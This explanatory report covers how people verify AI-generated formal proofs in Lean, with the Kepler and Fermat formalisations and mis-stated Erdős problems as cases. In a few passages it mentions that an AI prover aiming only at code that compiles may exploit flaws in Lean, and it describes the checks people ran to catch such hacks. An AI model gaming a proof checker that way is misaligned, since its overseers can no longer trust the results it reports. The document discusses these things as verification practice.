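# Trust in AI-generated formal proofs: who checks the proofs when machines write more than people can read

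## What a proof checker checks and what is left to people

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language strict enough that a computer program can check every step. People write and check these proofs in software called proof assistants; the main ones are Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them to check whether long arguments are correct, and engineers use them to show that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what it should do. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2015, is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

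Until recently, people wrote nearly all formal proofs by hand. AI systems now write them too, at lengths that nobody will read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that he offered no conventional written proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean code. Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and proved theorems that most Lean mathematics builds on, had well over two million lines in July 2026, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Anyone who accepts a proof several times that size relies on a checking program and on some human reading that no program can replace.

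### An even number plus an even number

Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof on paper is one line: if m is 2a and n is 2b, then m + n is 2(a + b). In Lean the definition, the theorem and the proof could look like this, with a remark after each line on who has to read it:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k  -- definition: a person

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)              -- the objects: a person
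    (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :          -- hypotheses: a person
    IsEven (m + n) := by                       -- conclusion: a person
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm                         -- proof: the kernel
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn                         -- proof: the kernel
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩                      -- proof: the kernel
```

The first line defines `n` as even when there is some natural number `k` with `n = 2 * k`. The theorem then takes two natural numbers, `m` and `n`, and the hypotheses `hm`, that `m` is even, and `hn`, that `n` is even. Its conclusion, after the colon, is that `m + n` is even. Everything after `:= by` is the proof. The two `obtain` lines extract the numbers `a` and `b` from the hypotheses, with the equations `m = 2 * a` and `n = 2 * b`. The last line gives `a + b` as the value of `k` for `m + n` and uses `omega`, a built-in routine for simple arithmetic,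 to prove that `m + n = 2 * (a + b)`.

To understand what this code establishes, a reader needs to read only the definition and the three lines of the theorem's statement. A mistake in the last three lines would make Lean reject the file, but it could not change what the theorem means.

Lean can miss a mistake in the definition. Suppose the author had typed `2 * n = 2 * k` instead of `n = 2 * k`. Every number would then count as "even", since `k` can be `n`. The same three-line proof would still work, so Lean would accept the file, but the result would be worthless. The name `IsEven` is there for human readers and doesn't affect the check.

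### The kernel, the axioms and `sorry`

Programming languages sort data into types, and a compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean applies the same system to mathematical statements. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explain that each proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. In one of their examples, the proof that 3 is odd is a pair made up of the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2·1 + 1. The implication "if P then Q" is the type of functions that turn a proof of P into a proof of Q, and a "for all x" statement is also a type of functions. The proof of the theorem about even numbers is therefore a function that takes two numbers, with evidence that each is even, and returns evidence that their sum is even. Lean checks the proof by checking that this function has the type written in the theorem's statement,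 which is laborious but needs no insight.

The kernel is the small part of Lean that does this check. Tactics such as `obtain` and `omega` are programs that construct the proof object, and the kernel receives only the finished object. If a bug makes a tactic construct an invalid proof object, the kernel rejects it. Likewise, if a language model guesses a thousand times and is right once, the kernel rejects the wrong guesses. People therefore do not need to trust the AI system that found a proof. Under the de Bruijn criterion, trust should rest only on a small program that re-checks the final proof, so the software that searched for it can be unreliable.

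The criterion only helps if the kernel is small enough for people to read. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, while *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a figure of a couple of thousand. The figures may count different things, but a specialist can read the whole kernel at either length. Even a small kernel can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how the kernel accepted a proof of a contradiction in July 2026.

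The kernel also needs starting points. Lean has three standard axioms, and most of Mathlib depends on them:

- Propositional extensionality (`propext`) makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere.
- Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) lets mathematicians glue related objects together. They can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers, for instance, where the pair (a, b) stands for a − b and two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) become the same integer when a + d = b + c.
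- Choice (`Classical.choice`) produces an element of any type that has at least one, without saying which. With it comes ordinary classical logic, in which one can prove that something exists without exhibiting it.

None of these would trouble a working mathematician. But Lean also lets an author add further axioms, including false ones, and it has a command, `sorry`, for leaving out a proof. The blog post *The Math Is Haunted* introduces `sorry` with a theorem that 2 = 2 whose whole proof is `sorry`. The file compiles, and it would also compile if the theorem were that 2 = 3. People routinely use `sorry` as a placeholder while they work on other parts of a project, but in a finished proof it means that a piece is missing.

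In Lean, the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If the proof or any result it relies on uses `sorry`, the list includes an axiom called `sorryAx`. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's page for people who believe they have proved something in Lean, allows only the three standard axioms in the list. Rute (2025), in a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, was slightly more lenient. He could imagine an acceptable proof that takes one important earlier result as an axiom because it is too hard to verify in Lean, but he added that every such axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

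A clean axiom list does not show everything a theorem assumes. An author can also put an assumption among the theorem's hypotheses, which `#print axioms` does not report. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes a project, EML, that formalised a whole research paper with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but a few of its corollaries depend on a condition that nobody has shown to be satisfiable. The project labels these corollaries honestly, but a reader who looked only at the axiom list would have missed the condition.

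The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checker's verdict to be right: the logic and its axioms, the kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel into machine code, the hardware, and the definitions and statement of the theorem. An author can enlarge it, for example by using Lean's `native_decide` tactic, which runs large computations as compiled code instead of inside the kernel. This is sometimes 10,000 times faster, according to Freer and Subramanian, but it adds an axiom that amounts to assuming Lean's compiler is correct. People can easily double-check the software and hardware by running another checker on another machine, but they can check the definitions and statement only by reading them.

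### Four questions for a claimed proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned these points into a test on 12 November 2026, on his Xena Project blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Before anyone says that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, four questions need an answer:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
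3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

People must answer the first question, and it can be easy. Buzzard gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error. In this case it is also harmless, because a false statement has no proof and anyone who tried to write one would soon find the mistake.

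An error in a formal statement is dangerous when the statement can still be proved. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* has a theorem named `primes_are_odd`, which concludes that p is odd from the hypotheses that p is prime and that p equals 4. No number satisfies both, so anything follows, and the kernel accepts the proof. Subtler errors can arise because Lean gives every function a value everywhere. Division by zero yields 0, and the derivative of a function is set to 0 at any point where it doesn't exist. Freer and Subramanian point to a Mathlib theorem that the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹, with no conditions on x or p. At x = 0 and p = ½ there is no derivative, but the theorem still holds because both sides are 0 by convention. A companion theorem includes the condition that x is not 0 or p is at least 1, but someone who uses the first theorem where the second is needed makes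 no formal error. Freer and Subramanian advise having a person other than the author read the statement before anyone works on a proof, and proving a few simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as intended.

How much a person must read to check a formal statement depends on the size of the definitions behind it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on the human oversight of AI systems, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as its example. The proof runs to hundreds of pages but the statement is short, so a person need only confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem, which is far less work than checking the proof. This is true for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement needs only whole numbers and powers, but much less true when the definitions are themselves large. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom announced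 a formal proof. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these lines carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group picked out the wrong group, the true one would be missing from the list, the classification would be false, and no proof could exist. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose, because admitting groups that don't belong would only make the theorem easier to prove.

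Sometimes the mismatch is obvious, but people overlook it because some Lean code exists. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code does not state the main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper.

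Lean and Mathlib change so fast that a single file may compile on one computer and fail on another, so the Lean community guidelines call for a complete repository, which fixes the exact version of everything the proof depends on. They also warn that if the project's main file does not import the file containing the theorem, the build can finish without errors even though the proof never reached the kernel. Size can also be a problem. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He had first put the code in a sandbox, because code from an AI system could in theory delete his files.

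Questions 1 and 3 are easy to confuse. A person can read a good statement in one file while Lean has checked a different theorem in another. One line of Lean can define the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 and give it an impressive name without proving it. An author can also redefine Lean's notation for the natural numbers or the plus sign, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. To catch such mismatches, someone writes the intended statement in a fresh file that imports only Mathlib, and a program such as Comparator compares it with the theorem in the author's code. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this for the Riemann Hypothesis, according to their joint statement of 21 November 2026, which the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reprinted.

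The last question, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* lists, is whether the proof exploits some fault in Lean. A system whose only goal is code that compiles may well find a workaround, and Freer and Subramanian note that this requires no intent to deceive. People can catch the crude cases by checking the axiom list. For the rest, they export the raw proof to a plain data file and run independent checkers on it, which other people wrote separately from Lean's kernel.

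Software can largely answer the second, third and fourth questions, given enough memory and someone willing to run it. For the first, the Lean community page allows one shortcut, which is to use a statement already in Mathlib. Mathlib's maintainers have already checked its formal statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, including the Riemann Hypothesis. For anything else, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement corresponds to the mathematical claim.

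### Correctness, meaning and understanding

A person can want three things from a proof: that it is correct, that it proves what was meant, and that somebody understands why the result is true. The kernel checks that the proof is correct. The altered definition of evenness, under which every number is even, shows that a correct proof can still fail to prove what was meant.

Understanding can be missing even when the other two are secure. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, challenged the Lean community to check a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen that he still had doubts about. Johan Commelin led the team that did it. According to a slide deck published by Lean (2026), they verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But they still learned something by writing the formalisation, and Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating the thick jungle of the proof.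 When an AI system writes the code, there may be nobody who learns about the proof in this way.

How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. An engineer may want a guarantee that a single "deny" rule in an access policy always overrides the "allow" rules. She needs the proof to be correct and the rule to be the right one, but she doesn't need an elegant argument. Mathematicians mostly do want the argument. The mathematician David Bessis holds that the intuitions people gain by proving a theorem are worth more than the proof, and that AI provers don't supply them. The forum post *the fall of the theorem economy* summarises his view.

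Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are enthusiasts for both Lean and AI, take a similar line in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They argue that when nobody doubted a theorem, the value of a formal proof lies only in what people can do with it beyond confirming the theorem. Their example is Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, which a team was formalising when the company Math, Inc. stepped in with AI-generated code in February 2026. Freer and Subramanian, writing that spring, report that the project merged more than 50,000 lines of AI-generated proof that month, free of `sorry`. Nobody had found a mathematical error in the generated code, but by October Avigad and colleagues could report that cleaning it up was more trouble than it was worth. The team did better to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI.

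### More proofs than readers

The simplest fear about theorem-proving AI is that people will come to trust a system, it will produce a wrong proof that nobody can check, and something important that depends on the proof will break. One safeguard is to use only proofs that a person could verify in reasonable time, but people will be tempted to lift this limit once the system seems reliable and the proofs beyond it are useful. Even if they keep the limit, there may be more proofs with important uses than all the available people can check. AI speeds up the production of proofs, and it may also leave fewer good checkers, since people have less reason to become skilled at proofs when a machine seems to do them better.

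A proof checker's small kernel can check a million proofs as readily as one, given the computer time, so the length of proofs is no longer what limits people. People still have to read the statements and definitions, and some will also want to understand the proofs. The verification gap is the amount by which the output that needs this attention exceeds what people have the time and skill to review. It can grow even if every kernel is perfect.

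Formal proofs are almost certainly getting easier to produce. In November 2026 Taylor, a mathematician, published instructions that he says let any colleague with a subscription to a leading AI model formally verify their own papers. Buzzard, who hosted the post, remarked that he would probably not have believed it in 2024. Software also now produces more formal statements than people can read. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* reports that Google DeepMind had software translate about a million competition problems into Lean to train its prover AlphaProof, and that the makers of Goedel-Prover did the same with 1.64 million. A wrong statement in training data does little harm because nobody relies on it as a theorem, but such errors would matter more if research mathematics were translated at that rate.

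The capacity to audit is harder to measure. A definition only has to be vetted once. Mathlib's experts checked the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and everyone who claims a proof of it can use their work. So the work is mainly in auditing new definitions, and ordinary research produces a great many of them. Freer and Subramanian counted 127,144 definitions in Mathlib in March 2026, and the other lecture notes give 134,678 for July, an increase of about 7,500 in roughly four months. That gives some idea of how many a large community can add with care, though AI tools helped with an unknown part of the increase. The classification of finite simple groups needed 5,600 lines of new definitions for a single theorem, and the community could need much longer than six weeks to audit six weeks of such announcements.

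People may also lose the skill they need to check formal statements. *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher's blog post about the solution of an open problem, predicts that there will be many proofs people don't understand, if only because they lack the time to go through them, but mostly trust anyway. The researcher doubts that the proof in question would have been possible without years spent on related results, and wonders whether anyone would put in those years if AI could give them the answer in an hour. Reading a formal statement well draws on much the same experience. Someone who has never struggled with a definition is unlikely to notice that it admits a case it should exclude. But the researcher's view of what made the proof possible is a guess about their own past, and testing it would require experiments on people who learn with and without AI.

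## Two formalisations of known proofs, Kepler and Fermat

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof of this claim, known as the Kepler conjecture, in August 1998. He reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite list of small clusters and used computers to rule out every cluster that might be denser than the pyramid. He submitted about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

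*Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years they were 99% certain that the proof was right, but they could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal still published the paper in 2005.

Refereeing had worked for Fermat's Last Theorem a few years earlier. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993, and two months into the review a referee's question exposed a critical gap, according to Anthropic's announcement of a formal proof of the theorem. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. But specialists could read his 129 pages of argument line by line, while much of Hales's proof was code.

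### Flyspeck

Hales started the Flyspeck project in January 2003 to remove the remaining doubt with a formal proof. (The name contains the letters F, P and K, for "formal proof of Kepler".) He rewrote the whole argument as a book-length blueprint, with the definitions and lemmas set out for people to formalise, and a team in several countries translated the text into HOL Light. The computations needed formal proofs too, since they were what the referees had been unable to certify:

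- Each cluster has a graph that records which balls are close to each other. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle to prove that the program listing the possible graphs misses none.
- For each graph, any counterexample to the conjecture would have to satisfy a set of linear inequalities. HOL Light checked that these sets have no solution, in tens of thousands of cases.
- The argument also depends on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities about distances, angles and volumes. Checking them in HOL Light took about 5,000 processor-hours.

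The team finished in August 2014. By Hales's account of October 2026, the formalisation took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code.

A person can read the final statement in a few minutes. The balls have radius 1, and a packing is a set of centres at least 2 apart. Every packing has a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a spherical region of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + c·r² centres. The region has the volume of r³ balls, so the first term is the number of balls it would hold at the pyramid's density. The second term allows for balls that stick out over the edge, and it matters less as r grows.

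The classification of the graphs is proved in Isabelle, and the final theorem in HOL Light takes it as a hypothesis. People therefore also had to check that the formal statements in the two systems meant the same thing.

In early 2026, Math, Inc. joined the formalisation of Viazovska's theorem, which solves the same problem in eight dimensions. People had already planned the project and written many of its definitions, and the company's AI system supplied the missing proofs. The company also produced a formal proof of the companion result in 24 dimensions. Six months later, Anthropic had an AI system write the definitions as well as the proofs.

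### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Buzzard's group at Imperial College London had been formalising Fermat's Last Theorem by hand since 2024. The papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles run to about 150 pages but depend on many earlier papers. Buzzard's plan, set out in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, was to formalise a modern version of the argument but not the papers it cites. He and several collaborators spent most of 2025 on a single theorem, that a certain space of functions is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have assumed it, but he wanted the objects it deals with to be in Mathlib.

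Anthropic's project began as a test by Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company who also leads a group at Columbia University. In the first attempts, the agents (copies of the AI model Claude run in parallel) soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and Shuze Chen of the Columbia lab DAPLab (2026) built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha.

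Prove2Me stores a project as a graph of theorem statements. To prove a large theorem, an agent posts smaller statements that together imply it, then writes a Lean proof that takes those statements as given. Other agents can work on the smaller statements at the same time, either splitting them further or proving them directly. Because the platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, Lean can check a proof without compiling the proofs of the statements it relies on. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for existing results.

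The run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. The agents did have a route to follow, a simplified form of Wiles's proof that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor published in 1995. It begins with a supposed solution of aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ and uses the numbers to build an elliptic curve, a curve defined by a cubic equation, known as the Frey curve. The rest of the argument shows that this curve cannot exist:

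1. Barry Mazur's work shows that a certain system of symmetries attached to the curve does not break into smaller pieces.
2. Wiles's method shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function.
3. Kenneth Ribet's theorem uses steps 1 and 2 to produce another modular form, of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so there was no solution to begin with.

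Buzzard noticed that the agents' version works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. This leaves no gap, he explained in *FLT*, a post on the Xena blog (4 September 2026), because an earlier human-written Lean project had covered the regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

During the run, agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. These reviews saved effort, but the theorem's correctness did not depend on them, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma.

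### Who checked the Fermat proof

When the platform marked the theorem "proved" on the evening of 17 August, nobody had yet checked the proof as a whole. Prove2Me had checked each proof on the assumption that the statements it relied on were true. Such checks are not enough by themselves, because two proofs that each assume the other's conclusion would both pass without proving either theorem. One of the agents warned the team of this within half an hour and recommended describing the result as "pending the independent re-check".

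The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning, outside the platform. A day later they built everything as a single Lean project, set up to fail if the final theorem used `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. They then ran Comparator, which confirmed that the theorem was the intended one and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. They also ran Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, with small published patches to make it faster, and it accepted every declaration.

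Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator himself, on a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him. He also looked for cheating, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He had an AI agent pick out every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof. He then read the hundred or so lines it returned, which set up a harmless convenience. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics the proof needs.

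None of this required anyone to read the 13 million lines. According to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed them as mathematics. This hardly matters for the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the build also derives Mathlib's statement of the theorem, which uses none of the agents' definitions. If an agent had defined a modular form wrongly, the proof would either have failed or have reached the right conclusion by an unexpected argument.

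Buzzard concluded that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from the work. He had been 99.9% sure of the proof already, and most number theorists were completely sure. For the Kepler conjecture, by contrast, the formal proof supplied a certainty that the referees could not. Buzzard was impressed that AI agents could formalise thousands of pages of literature in eleven days. He expects the same methods to make refereeing less painful and to find gaps in published work, including papers that rely on results "known to the experts". He has long worried about such gaps in the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory, and now expects to learn whether he was right to worry.

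### Time, lines and cost

| | Kepler (Flyspeck) | Fermat (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2003 to August 2014 | 7 to 17 August 2026 |
| Proof assistants | HOL Light and Isabelle | Lean |
| Human labour | About 20 work-years | A few instructions during the run; preparation not reported |
| Lines of code | About 500,000 | About 13 million |
| Lines per calendar day | About 120 | About 1.2 million |

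The Fermat code is 26 times as long as the Kepler code, and the agents wrote about 10,000 times as many lines per calendar day. The Flyspeck team wrote 25,000 lines per work-year, or a little over 100 lines per person per working day.

The Fermat run generated about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. It used an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to its commercial Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web estimated the cost at $300,000, or about 2 cents a line, based on Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens. If a work-year costs $100,000, a round figure used only for comparison, Flyspeck cost about $2 million, or $4 a line. Buzzard's five-year grant is £1 million.

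The $300,000 is only part of the cost. In the Hacker News discussion that jlebar (2026) started, one commenter pointed out that the run presumably used many more input tokens than output tokens. Others pointed out that the price of one run leaves out earlier failures and the cost of training the model. The run also drew on other people's earlier work. It used Mathlib throughout, took its opening steps from the Imperial group's blueprint, and adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and the project on regular primes.

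Even so, the cost of formalisation has clearly fallen a long way, including for smaller projects. Anthropic reports that its researchers used three personal subscriptions and took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Lines of code are a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains. The Fermat project has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without the text that software generated automatically. Much of the rest is repetition, because the agents proved each statement in isolation. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations found elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. These are Claude's own counts, but anyone can repeat them because the repository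 is public.

A human library tends to be shorter for the same mathematics, because its authors prove a lemma once, in a general form, and reuse it. The Fermat code is more than five times as long as Mathlib but covers a much narrower range of subjects. Line counts are also a poor measure of computation. Flyspeck's 500,000 lines don't reflect the 5,000 processor-hours that the nonlinear inequalities needed, and the Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. The 10,000-fold difference in speed is therefore only a difference in how fast the lines were written. The better evidence of progress is that a group of experts had planned five years for part of the task, and the agents finished all of it in eleven days, by an older route.

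### What happens to the code afterwards

Mathematicians add proofs to Mathlib so that other people can build on them, which requires more than a proof the kernel accepts. Reviewers also check whether the definitions are the right ones, whether the theorems are as general as they should be, and whether people could find them by name. The Fermat code does badly on all three. For example, Anthropic's agents proved Ribet's theorem only in the special case that the argument needs. The project's documentation warns against citing its versions of the classical theorems as formalisations of the general ones.

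This also changes how much people have to read. As long as a lemma serves only to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody needs to check its exact statement, because the final theorem is easy to read. Once another mathematician wants to use the lemma for something else, someone has to read its statement and every definition behind it. The project has 29,511 main theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, so people might want to reuse many results that nobody has audited.

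The code also takes a lot of work to maintain. Lean limits how long it will work on any one proof, and about 11,700 of the project's files override the default limit, some raising it to 2,000 times the default and some removing it. When the team moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. A maintainer would have to make similar repairs for later versions, in files that Anthropic published without comments.

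Mathlib could not absorb the project quickly even if the code were better. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, which other people review before the changes enter the library. Buzzard reported over 2,000 open requests in his blog post *Accelerating mathematics*. By mid-2026 Mathlib's contribution page listed over 2,600, according to Claude's assessment, and in September The Next Web reported around 3,000, with more than 600 in active review. Mathlib has grown by an average of roughly 250,000 lines a year over about nine years. At that pace, 10.5 million lines would take about 40 years. Removing the duplicates would shorten this considerably, but rewriting special cases as general theorems would add work.

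Mathlib's rules on AI also keep people in the process. Contributors must disclose their use of language models and understand everything that an AI system wrote for them, and the library does not currently accept reviews by AI systems. Human reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor, according to Buzzard. The rules make sense for a library whose value depends on people agreeing about its definitions, but they limit its growth to what a small group has time to review. Reviewers of number theory at the level of the Fermat proof must know both the mathematics and Lean. In *Accelerating mathematics*, Buzzard complained that technology companies hire the PhD students and postdocs he tries to train in both.

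He still has work to do on Fermat's Last Theorem. His grant commits him to adding the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to writing an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document. But the machine-written proof may help other people explain the older argument. A commenter in jlebar's thread has already linked to a tutorial that uses the machine-written proof as an outline.

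Claude itself suggested that people could write new Mathlib versions of the useful parts, such as modular curves and Galois representations, using the existing files as a worked reference. The sphere-packing team took a similar approach when it started again. Mathlib's reviewers still have to check the new code, but its authors can choose the definitions and general statements before asking anyone to read them.

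## Erdős problems where the formal statement was not the one meant

Everybody agrees on what Fermat's Last Theorem says, so people could easily confirm that the Lean statement matched it. The intended meaning of many open problems is less clear. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, sometimes wording the same one differently in several papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them since 2023 on the website Erdős Problems. In September 2026 it contained 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Google DeepMind keeps Lean versions of many of them in a public collection, Formal Conjectures. An AI system can prove a Lean version before anyone has settled what Erdős meant.

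### Problem 124

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Aristotle found a proof within hours.

The problem concerns sets of whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each number d in the set, add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 form such a set, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of numbers in the set, with each power used at most once.

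Aristotle proved a version that counts d⁰ = 1 as a power, which makes the problem easier. In the conjecture that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li published in 1996, the powers start at d or at any fixed higher power of d, and the chosen values of d must have no common factor. With 3, 4 and 7 as the values of d, 5 can be written as 4 + 1 in the easier version but can't be formed in the harder one.

The easier version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion, which concerns lists of whole numbers in increasing order that begin with 1. If no entry in such a list exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once. Here the list contains all the powers of the chosen numbers, including a 1 for each. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of a chosen number d below an entry x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d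 − 1). Adding these totals over all the chosen numbers gives at least x − 1, so the list meets the criterion. Without the 1s, each total is smaller by 1 and the argument can fail.

Kevin Buzzard asked on the Lean chat server for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied the same day, in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, which Nguyễn (2025) started. He wrote that the proof was correct and answered a question that Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, but that it appeared not to address the harder question in the 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997. The mathematician Terence Tao was more definite, saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that nobody had noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution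 to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's remark and Alexeev's view that his Lean statement was faithful to the wording on Bloom's site, or slightly stronger.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the case as a wrong formalisation that went undetected until the AI system found a trivial proof. Bloom's account suggests a different diagnosis. The Lean version in Formal Conjectures did contain an unintended extra hypothesis at first, but Aristotle's proof did not use it, according to Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*. Someone who compared Aristotle's result with the 1997 question would have found that they matched, and would have had to read the 1996 paper too to discover the problem.

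### Problem 728

Problem 728 takes a small positive number ε and two positive constants C and C′. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that:

- a and b are both greater than εn;
- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k;
- a + b − n lies between C·log n and C′·log n.

Bloom's site originally left out the upper bound in the last condition. Without it, the problem is trivial because a = b = n works for every large n, since both sides of the division are n!·n! and a + b − n is n, which is far more than C·log n. The upper bound excludes this answer. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* page warns, in a note beside the Lean statement, that the site displayed the trivial version. The Lean statement also fixes a smaller omission by requiring C′ to be larger than C. The ordinary-language version omits this condition, and if C′ isn't larger, no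 number can lie between the two bounds.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how people settled the problem's wording. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had written from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof resolved one version of the problem, but contributors to the site's forum decided it was only a partial result. They agreed on what the question should be, and on 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version. On 6 January Aristotle produced a new formal proof that covers every choice of constants with C′ larger than C.

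Lean could not have detected that the January 4 proof fell short, since the proof did establish its formal statement. Tao later described the problem as solved "in the spirit of the problem", as the site's community had reconstructed it. A stronger claim is probably impossible, since Erdős died in 1996 and cannot confirm what he meant.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

In both of these cases the fault was in the source, but usually it is in the translation. Firsching and colleagues sorted 291 corrected statements in Formal Conjectures by the cause of the error. In 252 of them, or 87%, the original text was accurate and the mistake was in the Lean code. In 23 the source relied on unstated conventions, and in the other 16 the source was wrong.

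A missing hypothesis can make a formal statement false. One problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 elements. The question is whether some element of one set plus some element of the other must be composite. The Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green meant the question for large N, as a number theorist would assume.

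A missing hypothesis can be harmless, and an auditor can be wrong about whether a theorem needs it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the theorem is true without it. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only in 0 and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Any complement of the null space works, and the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, provides one in every dimension.

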